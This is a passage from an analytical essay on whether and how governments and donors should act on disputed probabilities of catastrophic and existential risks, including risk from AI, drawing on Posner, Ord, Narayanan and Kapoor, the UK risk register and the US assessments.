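Governments and donors have to divide money among dangers even when people disagree about how likely each one is. Defenders of headline estimates argue that everyone who does this is already relying on probabilities. If the town in the earlier example refuses the $8 million barrier against a $100 million flood, it is acting as if the chance of a flood were below 8%, even if no councillor has thought of a number. On this view, the councillors might as well state the figure so that other people can challenge it.

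In *Catastrophe* (2004), the American judge and legal scholar Richard Posner estimated the probability of a disaster implied by actual spending against it. His method, which he called "inverse cost-benefit analysis", was to divide the yearly spending by the loss the disaster would cause. In *The Big One*, a review of the book, Parson (2007) reports that the world spent about $4 million a year on the danger from asteroids. Posner thought a two-kilometre asteroid might kill 1.5 billion people, a loss of $3 quadrillion at $2 million per life. The implied yearly probability is therefore about 1 in 750 million. Posner put the real chance at 1 in 250,000 per year, and even the lower figure of 1 in 2.4 million, from the curve of impacts described earlier, is about 300 times the implied probability. He concluded that people should spend more, and Parson found this persuasive.

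But we can't infer what people believe from a budget unless we also know what the money can achieve. Parson points out that if nothing can reduce a risk, the right amount to spend on it is zero, however likely the catastrophe is. The right amount is also small if a cheap measure would remove the risk completely.

The result also depends on which spending we count. Posner divided the $2 billion a year spent on American biological defence research by the $1 quadrillion cost of an attack that kills 100 million Americans, and got an implied probability of 1 in 500,000 per year. Reason's *What is Richard Posner So Afraid Of?* objected that intelligence work, military operations and ordinary medical research also protect people from such an attack. Including those, it guessed an implied probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000, or 50 to 500 times higher.

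The argument works for a choice like the flood barrier, where people know the cost and the effect. Even then, it gives only a limit on the probability. A council that refuses the barrier has committed itself to a probability below 8%, which could be 7% or one in a million.

### The size of the change

Gowers got his figure of more than eight million lives by taking 0.1% of the world's population. The figure is correct only if mathematicians lower the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, for instance from 10% to 9.9%. If they instead remove a thousandth of the existing risk, they save about 820,000 lives in expectation when that risk is 10%, and 82,000 when it is 1%.

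On the first reading, the headline estimate makes no difference, because lowering the risk from 10% to 9.9% saves as many lives in expectation as lowering it from 1% to 0.9%. The calculation requires an estimate of how much an action would change the risk, and the headline estimate only limits how large that change can be. Someone who puts the whole risk at 0.01% can't consistently believe that anybody will lower it by 0.1 percentage points.

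Ranking by headline estimates can go wrong. Suppose a donor can fund one of three programmes, each addressing a different hazard.

| Risk of extinction from the hazard | Share of that risk the programme removes | Reduction in percentage points | Lives saved in expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.1% | 0.01 | 820,000 |
| 1% | 5% | 0.05 | 4.1 million |
| 0.1% | 20% | 0.02 | 1.6 million |

Spending on the largest risk can be the worst use of the money. Gowers reports that Tsimerman, comparing two ways to make AI safer, readily admits that an international treaty to slow AI development would probably do far more than better mathematical theory, especially in the short term.

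Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, directly estimate a change in risk. They propose that the United States spend up to $400 billion over ten years on measures such as prototype vaccines, safer laboratories, wastewater monitoring for new pathogens and AI safety research. They think these would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points over the decade. Because the world will have fewer than 9 billion people, each of 330 million Americans would have at least a 5 in 9 chance of dying in such a catastrophe, so the reduction would save about 180,000 American lives in expectation. At $7 million per life, the lowest value the US Department of Transportation uses, that is worth about $1.27 trillion. Discounted by 7% a year for ten years, it is worth $646 billion, still well above the cost.

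Shulman and Thornley support the 0.1 points by asking readers to imagine a huge number of worlds that fit our present evidence. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of these worlds, which they call "a low bar". That estimate is also unmodeled, and it is arguably harder to make than a headline estimate because it requires a view about the remedies as well as the danger.

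### When do 1% and 10% lead to the same choice?

Ord thinks his disagreement with a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at 1 in 100 may matter little in practice, because a risk of 1% or of 10% would be "a key global priority". We can test this by working out the lowest probability at which an action is worth its cost. Let p be the probability of the catastrophe, f the share of the risk that the action removes, L the loss if the catastrophe happens and C the cost of the action. The action is worthwhile if p × f × L is greater than C, so the threshold is:

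p = C / (f × L)

In Shulman and Thornley's calculation, lowering the risk by one in a thousand is worth $646 billion to Americans, so L is about $646 trillion. Suppose a programme would remove 5% of a risk over the next decade.

| Cost of the programme | Threshold | If the risk is 1% | If the risk is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 0.3% | Fund it | Fund it |
| $1 trillion | 3.1% | Don't | Fund it |
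| $5 trillion | 15.5% | Don't | Don't |

Ord is right about the $100 billion programme, and the economist Charles Jones gives a reason to think that even a 1% risk justifies a lot of spending. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), he starts from the roughly $10 million that American policymakers are willing to spend to save a life. Avoiding a 1% risk of death is then worth $100,000 per person, which is more than the country's annual output per head. He concludes that the United States could justify spending 5% of its output on reducing the risk every year for two decades, depending on how effective the spending is.

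But a country can't treat every 1% risk this way, because ten of them would take half its output. The American Economic Association, in a summary of research, recommends that governments consider all potential catastrophes at once, which cost-benefit analyses typically don't do. When governments have to divide money among hazards, the difference between 1% and 10% matters again. Ord puts AI at 10% and engineered pandemics at about 3%. AI is the largest risk on his list, but at 1% it would rank below engineered pandemics.

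The difference can also matter when the precaution is to give something up. Posner considered whether to run the particle collider that some people feared would turn the Earth into strange matter. He assumed that the research was worth $400 million more than it cost and that losing the Earth would cost $600 trillion. If the chance of disaster is 1 in 10 million per year, the expected loss over ten years is about $500 million, which is more than the benefit, so the collider should not run. If the chance is 1 in 500 million per year, the expected loss is only about $10 million, so it should. But Posner valued lives at only $50,000 each here. At his usual $2 million, the $10 million loss becomes about $400 million, which cancels out the benefit.

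*The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2026) addresses a similar question about AI that could do all human work. It compares a safe world in which the economy grows by 1.75% a year with a gamble that brings either immediate extinction or much faster growth. The table gives the highest risk of extinction that a planner acting for everyone should accept if she discounts the future by 3% a year.

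| Value of extra consumption | Growth with AI | Highest acceptable risk |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps rising without limit | 30% a year | 45% |
| Keeps rising without limit | 5% a year | 8.7% |
| Levels off as people get richer | 30% a year | 0.28% |

In the first row, the planner should take the gamble whether the risk is 1% or 10%. In the last row, she should refuse it at either risk. (Growiec and Prettner's text gives the figure in that row as 0.0028%, apparently because of a misplaced decimal point.) The middle row is the only one where her choice depends on which risk she faces. People who disagree about AI development may therefore disagree more about the value of being very rich than about the probability of extinction.

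### Deciding without a probability

Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, argued more generally in a 2020 reply to Beard, Rowe and Fox that the probability of existential catastrophe is worth estimating only when the answer would affect a decision, because estimating it well takes a lot of work. If an action reduces a risk and has no downside, people should take it whether the risk is large or small. He adds that officials often make important decisions about these risks without any figures, and that they tend to learn more from the analysis than from the resulting number. He summarises the argument in the institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*.

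People can justify Shulman and Thornley's pandemic measures, for example, without estimating the chance that a pandemic kills everyone. Covid-19 cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad comes about once a century, so the yearly risk is about 1%. Lowering it to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, which is more than the measures would cost.

Baum's argument is less helpful to someone with a fixed budget. Almost every action has a downside if it uses money that could pay for another one. A donor who knows that five programmes are all worthwhile still has to choose between them.

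Baum also warns that many published figures leave out part of the calculation. The probability of an existential catastrophe from nuclear war is the probability of a war multiplied by the probability that its effects are severe enough to count. Most of the sources that Beard, Rowe and Fox surveyed did not estimate the second factor. This omission matters for priorities because different measures affect each factor. Stockpiling food, for example, might help people survive a war but won't prevent one. In *Existential Risk Assessment* (2020), Beard, Rowe and Fox broadly agree with Baum and add that context determines which claims about probability are appropriate.

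### The optimizer's curse

Choosing the action with the highest estimated benefit creates another problem, which Smith and Winkler (2006) named and analysed in *The Optimizer's Curse*. Every estimate contains some error, and the top-ranked option probably ranks first partly because someone overestimated its benefit. It will therefore tend to disappoint, even if the estimates are unbiased on average.

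Suppose ten causes are equally good, and the estimate for each is typically wrong by a factor of ten, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one order of magnitude. The largest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the top-ranked cause will look about 10^1.54, or 35, times better than it is. With 30 causes, it will look about 110 times better.

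The curse is weaker if the causes differ in value. Smith and Winkler (2007), in *Correction to* "The Optimizer's Curse", give revised figures for three options. If the options are equally good, the highest estimate is too high by 0.85 standard deviations on average. If their true values are one standard deviation apart, the excess falls to 0.54, and the best option has the highest estimate 73% of the time. If they are three standard deviations apart, the excess is 0.07, and the best option almost always has the highest estimate. With errors of one order of magnitude, each of three causes would have to be a thousand times as valuable as the next for people to rank them that reliably.

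The curse also biases choices towards the options we know least about. In *The best cause will disappoint you*, titotal simulated a donor choosing among 30 charities, half of them "grounded" and half "speculative". Both kinds were equally good on average, but the errors in the estimates were four times as large for the speculative ones. A speculative charity had the highest estimate 93% of the time. The donor would have saved nearly twice as many lives by ignoring the speculative charities and funding the best-looking grounded one.

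This is a serious concern for anyone who ranks existential risks against better-understood problems. It would also explain Thorstad's observation that the highest estimates are now for the hazards with the least evidence, although those hazards might simply be the most dangerous.

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which is a view of how good such options usually are before anyone has studied this one:

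adjusted estimate = w × estimate + (1 − w) × prior guess

w = 1 / (1 + (spread of errors / spread of true values)²)

In titotal's simulation, the true values had a spread of 100 lives and the prior guess was zero. The errors had a spread of 50 lives for grounded charities, so the weight on the estimate, w, is 0.8. For speculative charities the errors had a spread of 200 lives, so w is 0.2. An estimate of 250 lives therefore becomes 200 for a grounded charity and 50 for a speculative one. The donor chose better with this correction than with any of the simpler rules.

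The correction worked so well because titotal knew the true spread. Suppose instead that a cause appears to save 1,000 lives per million dollars and the estimate is typically wrong by a factor of ten. The next table applies the formula to orders of magnitude.

| Lives a typical cause saves per million dollars | Typical spread of true values | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | A factor of 10 | 100 |
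| 0.1 | A factor of 10 | 10 |
| 10 | A factor of 1,000 | 630 |

Charity evaluators have some evidence for choosing among these priors, because they can see how earlier programmes turned out. For example, GiveWell multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13, largely because the evidence comes from follow-ups to a single experiment. But nobody has a record of past attempts to prevent human extinction. A sceptic and a worried person who start with different priors can both apply the formula correctly and still disagree by a factor of 63, as in the last two rows.

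### Tiny probabilities and enormous stakes

Some arguments for reducing existential risk count all the people who might live in the future. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* cites an estimate of 10^52 people. If that is right, an action with a one in 10^30 chance of saving them is worth 10^22 lives in expectation, over a trillion times the present population. Nobody can prove that the chance of preventing extinction by writing a poem is below one in 10^30. Critics object that such a calculation could justify writing the poem, not writing it, or anything else.

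Economists had a similar dispute over the work of Martin Weitzman, who studied catastrophic climate change. Bailey reports in *How much should we pay to avoid the tiny risk* that the economist William Nordhaus objected that, on Weitzman's assumptions, the world should be willing to pay $10 trillion to avoid a one in 100 billion chance of an asteroid impact. That would make sense only if preventing the impact were worth a trillion trillion dollars.

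One reply, which is correct, is that headline estimates such as Ord's one in six or a sceptic's 1% are not tiny. But the relevant number for a donor is how much her money changes the risk, and that may be tiny even if the total risk is large.

Shulman and Thornley prefer to leave future generations out of the calculation. They say the argument from vast stakes "overshoots", because a government that followed it would impose extreme hardship on people today, for instance by cutting pensions and medical care, for minuscule reductions in risk. No democratic government could keep such a policy. They calculate that their own programme would bring $646 billion in benefits, about 80% of which ($517 billion) would go to Americans already alive, so it passes a cost-benefit test without counting anyone else. If we count only people now alive, the stakes cannot exceed about 8.2 billion lives, and a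 one in 10^30 chance of saving them is worth practically nothing.

In *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, Thorstad (2023) argues that the stakes are much smaller than people claim, even if future generations count fully. People who calculate the stakes often assume that an action lowers the risk for all time, when it probably affects only the near future. They also ignore the other risks humanity will still face and how populations actually grow and shrink. A *Summary* of the paper reports that after he corrected the first two mistakes in an estimate for biological risks, ordinary charities that save a year of life for about $100 looked better than reducing those risks, perhaps by orders of magnitude.

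If the risk of extinction is one in six in every century, humanity will survive for five more centuries on average. If we remove all the risk from this century and none from later ones, the average rises to six, a gain of one century. The gain is the same whatever the constant risk is, because a higher risk makes this century more dangerous but also shortens the future we would save.

Ord expects the risk to fall if humanity gets through the present dangerous period. If it fell to 1 in 10,000 per century from the next century on, eliminating this century's one-in-six risk would add about 1,700 centuries to humanity's future on average. So people who appeal to vast stakes need a probability for dangers thousands of years away, and they have even less evidence for that than Ord has for his estimate for this century.

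A donor can also limit how far any one argument moves her. The forum page for *The best cause will disappoint you* describes "cluster thinking", in which a shaky argument that one cause is 100,000 times better than another gets no more weight than a shaky argument that it is 10 times better. Smith and Winkler's formula has a similar effect. If a calculation could easily be wrong by ten orders of magnitude and true values typically vary by one, w is about 0.01, and a cause that looks 10^22 times better than average comes out less than twice as good. But this result again depends on the prior. A donor who thought a few causes might be astronomically better than the rest would reduce the estimate by much less.

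### Actions that suit many probabilities

In robust decision making, the planner tests each option against a wide range of probabilities instead of a single one, finds where it fails, and looks for an option that does acceptably well across the range. A related method, info-gap theory, measures how wrong an estimate could be before an option no longer meets some minimum standard. Yakov Ben-Haim's *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (2020) applies info-gap theory to the tendency of the option that looks best to turn out worse than estimated.

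Suppose a country has $10 billion to spend on protection against an engineered pandemic that would cost it $10 trillion. It could improve ventilation in public buildings, which would save $15 billion by reducing ordinary disease and would also remove 10% of the pandemic risk. Or it could build refuges, which would halve the expected loss from the pandemic but have no other use. The table shows each option's average gain after subtracting the $10 billion.

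| Chance of the pandemic | Ventilation | Refuges |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $5.1 billion | −$9.5 billion |
| 0.1% | $6 billion | −$5 billion |
| 1% | $15 billion | $40 billion |
| 10% | $105 billion | $490 billion |

Ventilation is worth the money at every probability, so it is the robust choice for a planner who wants to avoid a loss. She doesn't need to know whether the chance is 0.01% or 10%. This supports Baum's view that a good decision sometimes requires no probability.

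Another common rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, where regret is the gap between what an option achieves and what the best option would have achieved. If the planner considers the whole range, ventilation could fall short of refuges by up to $385 billion, while refuges could fall short of ventilation by up to $14.6 billion, so she should build the refuges. If she thinks any chance above 0.5% is implausible, the largest regret from ventilation drops to $5 billion, and she should choose ventilation. The answer changes when the top of her range passes about 0.74%.

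She therefore still has to decide which probabilities are plausible, and people who disagree about headline estimates will disagree about that too. She also has to decide which side effects to include. Vaccine research could protect people from an engineered virus, for example, but a laboratory accident could release one. If she counts every conceivable way an action might backfire, no action will be robust, and if she leaves some out, she is judging them too unlikely to matter.

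## Should governments act on numbers that cannot be justified to sceptics?

A donor can rely on her own judgement about which probabilities are plausible because she is spending her own money, but a government owes people reasons because it spends their money and can punish them if they disobey. Narayanan and Kapoor base their case against using estimates of AI risk in policy on this difference. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they contrast policy with odds on the Kentucky Derby, which nobody has to explain because listeners are free to ignore them.

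Their argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A state should not limit people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject.
2. A policymaker who acts on a forecaster's probability must therefore be able to explain it to the public, and the explanation has to come from the forecaster.
3. A forecaster can persuade a sceptic with past cases, a reliable theory or a relevant record of accuracy, and nobody has any of these for extinction by AI.
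4. Governments should therefore not use such probabilities to justify costly restrictions.

The first premise resembles the philosopher John Rawls's view that citizens should settle basic political questions with reasons that other reasonable citizens could accept, and should appeal to science only where its conclusions are not controversial. But Rawls was writing about constitutional questions and basic justice, and governments routinely base ordinary policy on disputed forecasts. A central bank that expects inflation raises interest rates, making mortgages more expensive, even though some competent economists reject the forecast. If the premise requires every reasonable person to accept the number, it is too strict, because it would rule out decisions like this. If it requires only that people accept the way the decision was made, a parliament could satisfy it by hearing experts who disagree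 and then voting for a restriction.

Narayanan and Kapoor seem to take a position in between, asking for stronger justification when a policy is more burdensome and when the burden falls on particular people. Their example is a ban on releasing AI models that anyone can download and modify. The people and companies that benefit from these models would have to give them up because of a speculative risk. For less burdensome measures, such as preparing for economic disruption, they think it matters less whether every reasonable person accepts the forecast.

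The conclusion is also narrower than it may sound. It rules out a number as the reason for a restriction, but legislators may have other reasons. When the United States paused funding for virus experiments in 2014, officials could point to recent accidents in government laboratories, and did not need Lipsitch and Inglesby's figures or Fouchier's. (Withholding money is also a milder use of power than a ban.)

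### Who has to prove what?

Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on people who want restrictions, who must justify their estimates and answer the suspicion that the estimates are too high. Narayanan and Kapoor deliberately leave out reasons why forecasters might underestimate the risk. They find those reasons less persuasive, but their main defence of this omission is that nobody is using low estimates to argue for restrictions. If somebody did, the two would want to examine the low estimates just as closely.

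This may be a fair rule for a political debate, but it can't show that the risk is low. Someone who lists only the reasons for overestimation hasn't learned whether the estimates are too high on balance. A burden of proof determines what to do when the evidence can't settle a question, and societies assign it differently depending on which mistake they fear more. In most countries a publisher doesn't have to prove that a book is harmless, but a drug company has to show that a medicine is safe before selling it. Narayanan and Kapoor treat AI models more like books, while people who want developers to prove safety first treat them more like drugs. The latter point out that a developer may endanger people who never agreed to the risk.

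Narayanan and Kapoor write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase existential risk. A reader who commented on the essay asked how they can be confident of this if nobody can estimate the risk. They could be right that restrictions increase the risk without knowing how large it is, just as a driver can know that worn tyres make an accident more likely without knowing the chance of one. But they would need an argument that restrictions increase the risk, and they left that to a later essay.

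They don't want governments to do nothing. They recommend policies that suit a range of estimates and are "on balance helpful even if the risk is negligible". This sounds like robust decision making, but it is stricter. If a policy also has ordinary benefits worth B, it passes the earlier cost-benefit test when:

B + p × f × L > C

Here p × f × L is again the expected loss that the policy prevents, and C is the policy's cost. If the policy must be worthwhile even when p is negligible, the test becomes B > C. The risk of extinction can then help officials choose among policies that pass, but it cannot make a policy pass. Better computer security at AI companies might pass, because it also prevents ordinary theft, but a pause in AI development almost certainly would not.

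The same reader asked whether policies should also be helpful if the risk is high. A subsidy for faster AI development might be worth its cost if the risk is zero but do great harm if it is 10%. Narayanan and Kapoor's demand that a policy suit a range of estimates could exclude the subsidy only if the range goes up to 10%, and they don't give an upper limit.

They could reply that B > C is a rule about what governments may do, and that following it doesn't mean believing the risk is zero. That is consistent, but how much harm the rule does depends on the risk. If the risk is really 10%, the rule forbids some of the most valuable policies a government could adopt, and someone who believes the 10% figure has as much reason to reject the rule as a sceptic has to reject the figure.

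Another commenter pointed out that a risk estimate depends on what people are expected to do about the risk, which complicates its use in policy. If astronomers found a large asteroid heading for the Earth, people would try to divert it. An estimate of the risk that assumes they will succeed is close to zero, but that is no reason to cancel the attempt. Officials need to know the risk if nobody acts. This is easy to define for asteroids but not for AI, because companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a product that people will buy. Two forecasters who say 5% may therefore be assuming very different amounts of safety work. Few forecasters describe the policies they assume in their headline estimates, but they could, so the commenter went too far in concluding that probabilities are useless here.

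### Forecasts without a clear reference class

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus when she replied to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that governments can use a probability even when nobody can name a good reference class. One reason is that they can watch it change. On 15 December 2021, forecasters on Metaculus gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. They had raised this to 45% by 28 January, when President Biden called an invasion a "distinct possibility", and to 70% by 11 February. Russia invaded on 24 February. During those weeks, newspapers published confident articles on both sides, which an official would have struggled to combine into one assessment.

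This is good evidence that forecasts can help governments with unusual events. It is weaker evidence about extinction, because forecasters could draw on Russia's seizure of Crimea in 2014 and public pictures of its troops near the border. Hickman's second example, forecasting the use of nuclear weapons today, is closer to extinction. James Acton, a nuclear policy expert, compared it to forecasting a modern American presidential election from only the results before 1804. He thought people should try anyway, partly because trying would make them ask how particular events, such as a Ukrainian attempt to retake Crimea, would change the odds.

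Hickman thinks this is also the main use of forecasts about existential risk. Officials can learn which events would come before a catastrophe, and disagreement between overall risk estimates matters less. She imagines a sceptic who puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that cuts off American electricity for a day at 1%. After such an attack, he raises his estimate of the risk to one in a thousand, while a worried person who had put the risk at 10% and the chance of the attack at 80% moves only to 10.2%.

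The sceptic's numbers aren't coherent, because someone who starts at one in a million and thinks the attack 1% likely can rise to at most one in 10,000 if it happens. The example still shows how stating probabilities for an early event can reveal what each person expects and what would alarm them.

Hickman's strongest argument is that if governments acted only on numbers they could justify to everyone, they would give more attention to the hazards that are easiest to measure, which need not be the most dangerous. Scientists can make a solid case that an asteroid is very unlikely to cause extinction soon, but they can only speculate about AI. She doesn't think this difference should make the asteroid estimate matter more to a government.

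None of this shows that an unmodeled estimate can justify a ban. Hickman defends the numbers as information, while Narayanan and Kapoor object mainly to using them to justify coercion. A minister could reasonably order contingency plans because forecasters had raised their estimate from 34% to 70%, but would need better reasons to conscript anyone.

### The British register

Governments already assess the likelihood of events with few or no precedents. The UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. It covers 95 risks, from floods to nuclear miscalculation between other countries. For each one, officials describe a "reasonable worst-case scenario", the worst version they consider plausible, and estimate the chance that it will happen within five years, or within two years for malicious acts such as cyberattacks, because those threats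 change faster.

In *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), the government gives five bands of likelihood: below 0.2%, 0.2% to 1%, 1% to 5%, 5% to 25%, and above 25%. The National's *New government register lists most serious threats posed to the UK* (2023), which covered an earlier edition, quoted the explanation that the top band is so low because all the risks are relatively unlikely. The likelihoods cover different periods for different risks, which can mislead people who compare bands. A steady threat with a 4% chance of causing a cyberattack in two years is in the middle band, but its chance over five years would be 9.7%, which is in the next band up.

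UK officials put a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen, in which up to half the population falls ill, in the 5% to 25% likelihood band, equivalent to about 1% to 5.6% a year. According to the government's *Risk assessment methodology* for the 2023 risk register, departments used data, models and expert analysis to estimate a percentage for each accident or natural hazard, then converted it to a score. Readers see only the band and have to trust officials about the rest. The 2023 entry on *Nuclear miscalculation not involving the UK* has error bars around its likelihood, so officials were willing to publish an uncertain estimate for an event without a clear precedent.

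The next table shows where some well-known estimates would fall if the risk were spread evenly over the period.

| Estimate | Chance in five years | British band |
|---|---|---|
| Ord, existential catastrophe: one in six in a century | 0.9% | 0.2–1% |
| Ord, AI: 1 in 10 in a century | 0.5% | 0.2–1% |
| Ord, nuclear war: 1 in 1,000 in a century | 0.005% | Below 0.2% |
| Superforecasters in 2022, extinction by AI: 0.38% by 2100 | 0.02% | Below 0.2% |
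| Hubinger, AI kills everyone: more than 10% in a decade | More than 5% | 5–25% or higher |

Ord's total is in the second-lowest band, and the lowest band is as uninformative about rare events as the American intelligence agencies' "remote". A five-year period is also too short for a danger that might arrive in 2060. The register isn't designed for such dangers. A reasonable worst case excludes "highly unlikely extremes", and the government assesses AI by a separate method as a chronic risk, like climate change. Officials must still consider how AI could worsen acute risks such as cyberattacks.

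The register therefore gives limited support to each side. It shows that a democratic government can publish probabilities that rest partly on judgement without causing much protest. But the government mostly uses them to prepare, for example with stockpiles and emergency teams that would help in many kinds of disaster, and Narayanan and Kapoor approve of policies like these.

### The American assessments

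A 2022 US law, now in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, requires the Secretary of Homeland Security to give Congress expert estimates of the total global catastrophic and existential risk over the next 30 years. It also requires separate estimates for each of the most worrying threats, but only "where reasonably feasible and credible".

The research organisation RAND carried out the first assessment. Willis, Anu Narayanan and colleagues (2024) covered six hazards in *Global Catastrophic Risk Assessment*, but they gave numbers for only some of them and declined to for the others.

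| Hazard | What the assessment gives for likelihood |
|---|---|
| Asteroid about 3 km across | Once in about 10 million years |
| Supervolcanic eruption | About 1 in 15,000 per year |
| Warming above 4°C | Less than 1% |
| Nuclear war this century | Other people's estimates, from negligible to over 80% |
| Severe pandemic | No figure, only factors that raise or lower the risk |
| Catastrophe involving AI | No figure; "deeply uncertain" |

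Over the 30 years that Congress asked about, the probabilities in the first two rows come to about 1 in 330,000 and 0.2%. The summary gives no total for all six hazards. It says only that global catastrophic risk has been increasing and will probably keep increasing over the coming decade.

Willis and colleagues did not focus on probabilities because there is little evidence about many of the hazards, and they doubted that even a careful survey of experts would help with the newest and least understood ones. They also thought that ranking such different hazards by probability would hide more than it revealed. A supervolcano and a nuclear war, for example, have different causes and different kinds of evidence. Willis and colleagues instead described how each catastrophe could unfold, how good the evidence is, and where people could intervene. For a severe solar storm, a country could shield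 its electrical equipment, switch off the grid when a warning comes, or keep spare transformers.

They did not treat missing evidence as reassuring, noting that low confidence in an estimate is not the same as a low probability. They also warned, as Hickman does, against focusing on hazards because they are easy to measure.

The assessment gave no probability for the risk from AI, but it still raised difficult policies. It listed pausing AI development until safety protocols exist as one option for reducing the risk, without recommending it. An official who wanted to know whether a pause would do more good than harm would have to supply her own probability. The law requires a new assessment every ten years, so the next is due in 2033.

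Congress also asked for a study of nuclear risk. Martin Hellman, the cryptographer who multiplied estimates for four steps to calculate the chance of nuclear war, had proposed that leading scientific bodies estimate how often deterrence fails. According to the Johns Hopkins APL, an American research laboratory, his proposal eventually led to the study.

The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) reviewed methods but did not perform a risk analysis, so it did not provide the estimate Hellman wanted. The committee concluded that there is little direct evidence for estimating the probability of nuclear war, that analysts often have only expert opinion for some parts of the problem, and that the policy relevance of an overall figure is unclear. It was more positive about smaller questions, such as how likely a border detector is to pick up radioactive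 material or which nuclear facilities inspectors should visit. It thought that comparing the risks under different options may help officials more than an absolute number.

The committee did not reject subjective probabilities. One method it considered starts with extreme upper and lower limits on the chance of a nuclear incident and gradually narrows them. When statistics are scarce, its follow-up, the National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2024), recommends Bayesian methods, which combine expert opinion, models and data from similar situations. After seven months of classified meetings, the committee reported that the agencies it heard from mostly assess the threat of nuclear war through intelligence, war games and attempts to work out how an adversary would decide. American nuclear policy is extremely expensive and could kill millions of people,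 yet no agreed probability of nuclear war supports it. If Narayanan and Kapoor's standard applied to every grave decision, much of this policy would fail it too, whichever direction the policy took.

### Probabilities for emissions

Climate scientists had a similar dispute about 25 years ago. In 2000 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published 40 scenarios for greenhouse gas emissions up to 2100, with different assumptions about population, economic growth and technology. It did not say which were more likely. Using these scenarios, the panel projected in 2001 that the world would warm by 1.4 to 5.8°C between 1990 and 2100.

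The climatologist Stephen Schneider complained in *Nature* that policymakers could not do much with such a range. Someone planning a sea wall needs to know whether 5.8°C is a remote possibility or about as likely as 3°C. He argued that if experts gave no probabilities, people who knew less would invent their own, perhaps by treating every scenario as equally likely.

The probabilities assigned to different scenarios can greatly change the overall estimate. Suppose three scenarios give a 5%, 30% and 80% chance of warming by more than 3.5°C. If the scenarios are equally likely, the overall chance is about 38%. If their probabilities are 60%, 30% and 10%, it is 20%.

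Arnulf Grübler and Nebojsa Nakicenovic, who had helped write the scenarios, refused to assign probabilities. They replied in the same journal that natural scientists get probabilities from repeated measurements, whereas future emissions depend on one-time social changes and on choices people have not yet made. They considered any such probabilities subjective and feared that presenting them as expert opinion would hide how uncertain the future is.

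Their first reason is the frequency objection again, and it fails for emissions as it does for impeachments. The point about choices is better, because if the panel called high emissions unlikely, governments might relax and emissions might then rise. But a forecaster can handle this by stating which policies she assumes, as she can for AI.

The panel has mostly kept to Grübler and Nakicenovic's position. It still presents its scenarios as a way to explore uncertainty and not as predictions, but it gives probabilities for what the climate would do in each one. In its 2021 report on climate science, the panel judged that warming by the end of the century would very likely be 1.0 to 1.8°C with the lowest emissions it considered and 3.3 to 5.7°C with the highest. It attached no percentages to the scenarios themselves, but it said that recent changes in energy use had made the highest-emission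 scenarios unlikely. The panel has therefore conceded something to Schneider, because "unlikely" is a probability judgement in words.

Researchers could likewise estimate the effects of a nuclear war of a given size separately from the chance that it happens. Even estimating the effects is hard. The National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) reviewed the research on them, but it did no quantitative modelling and did not connect particular kinds of attack to their outcomes.

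Grübler and Nakicenovic declined to judge how much greenhouse gas people will emit, and Schneider was right that others would make that judgement instead. Willis and colleagues' figure of less than 1% for warming above 4°C depends on one.
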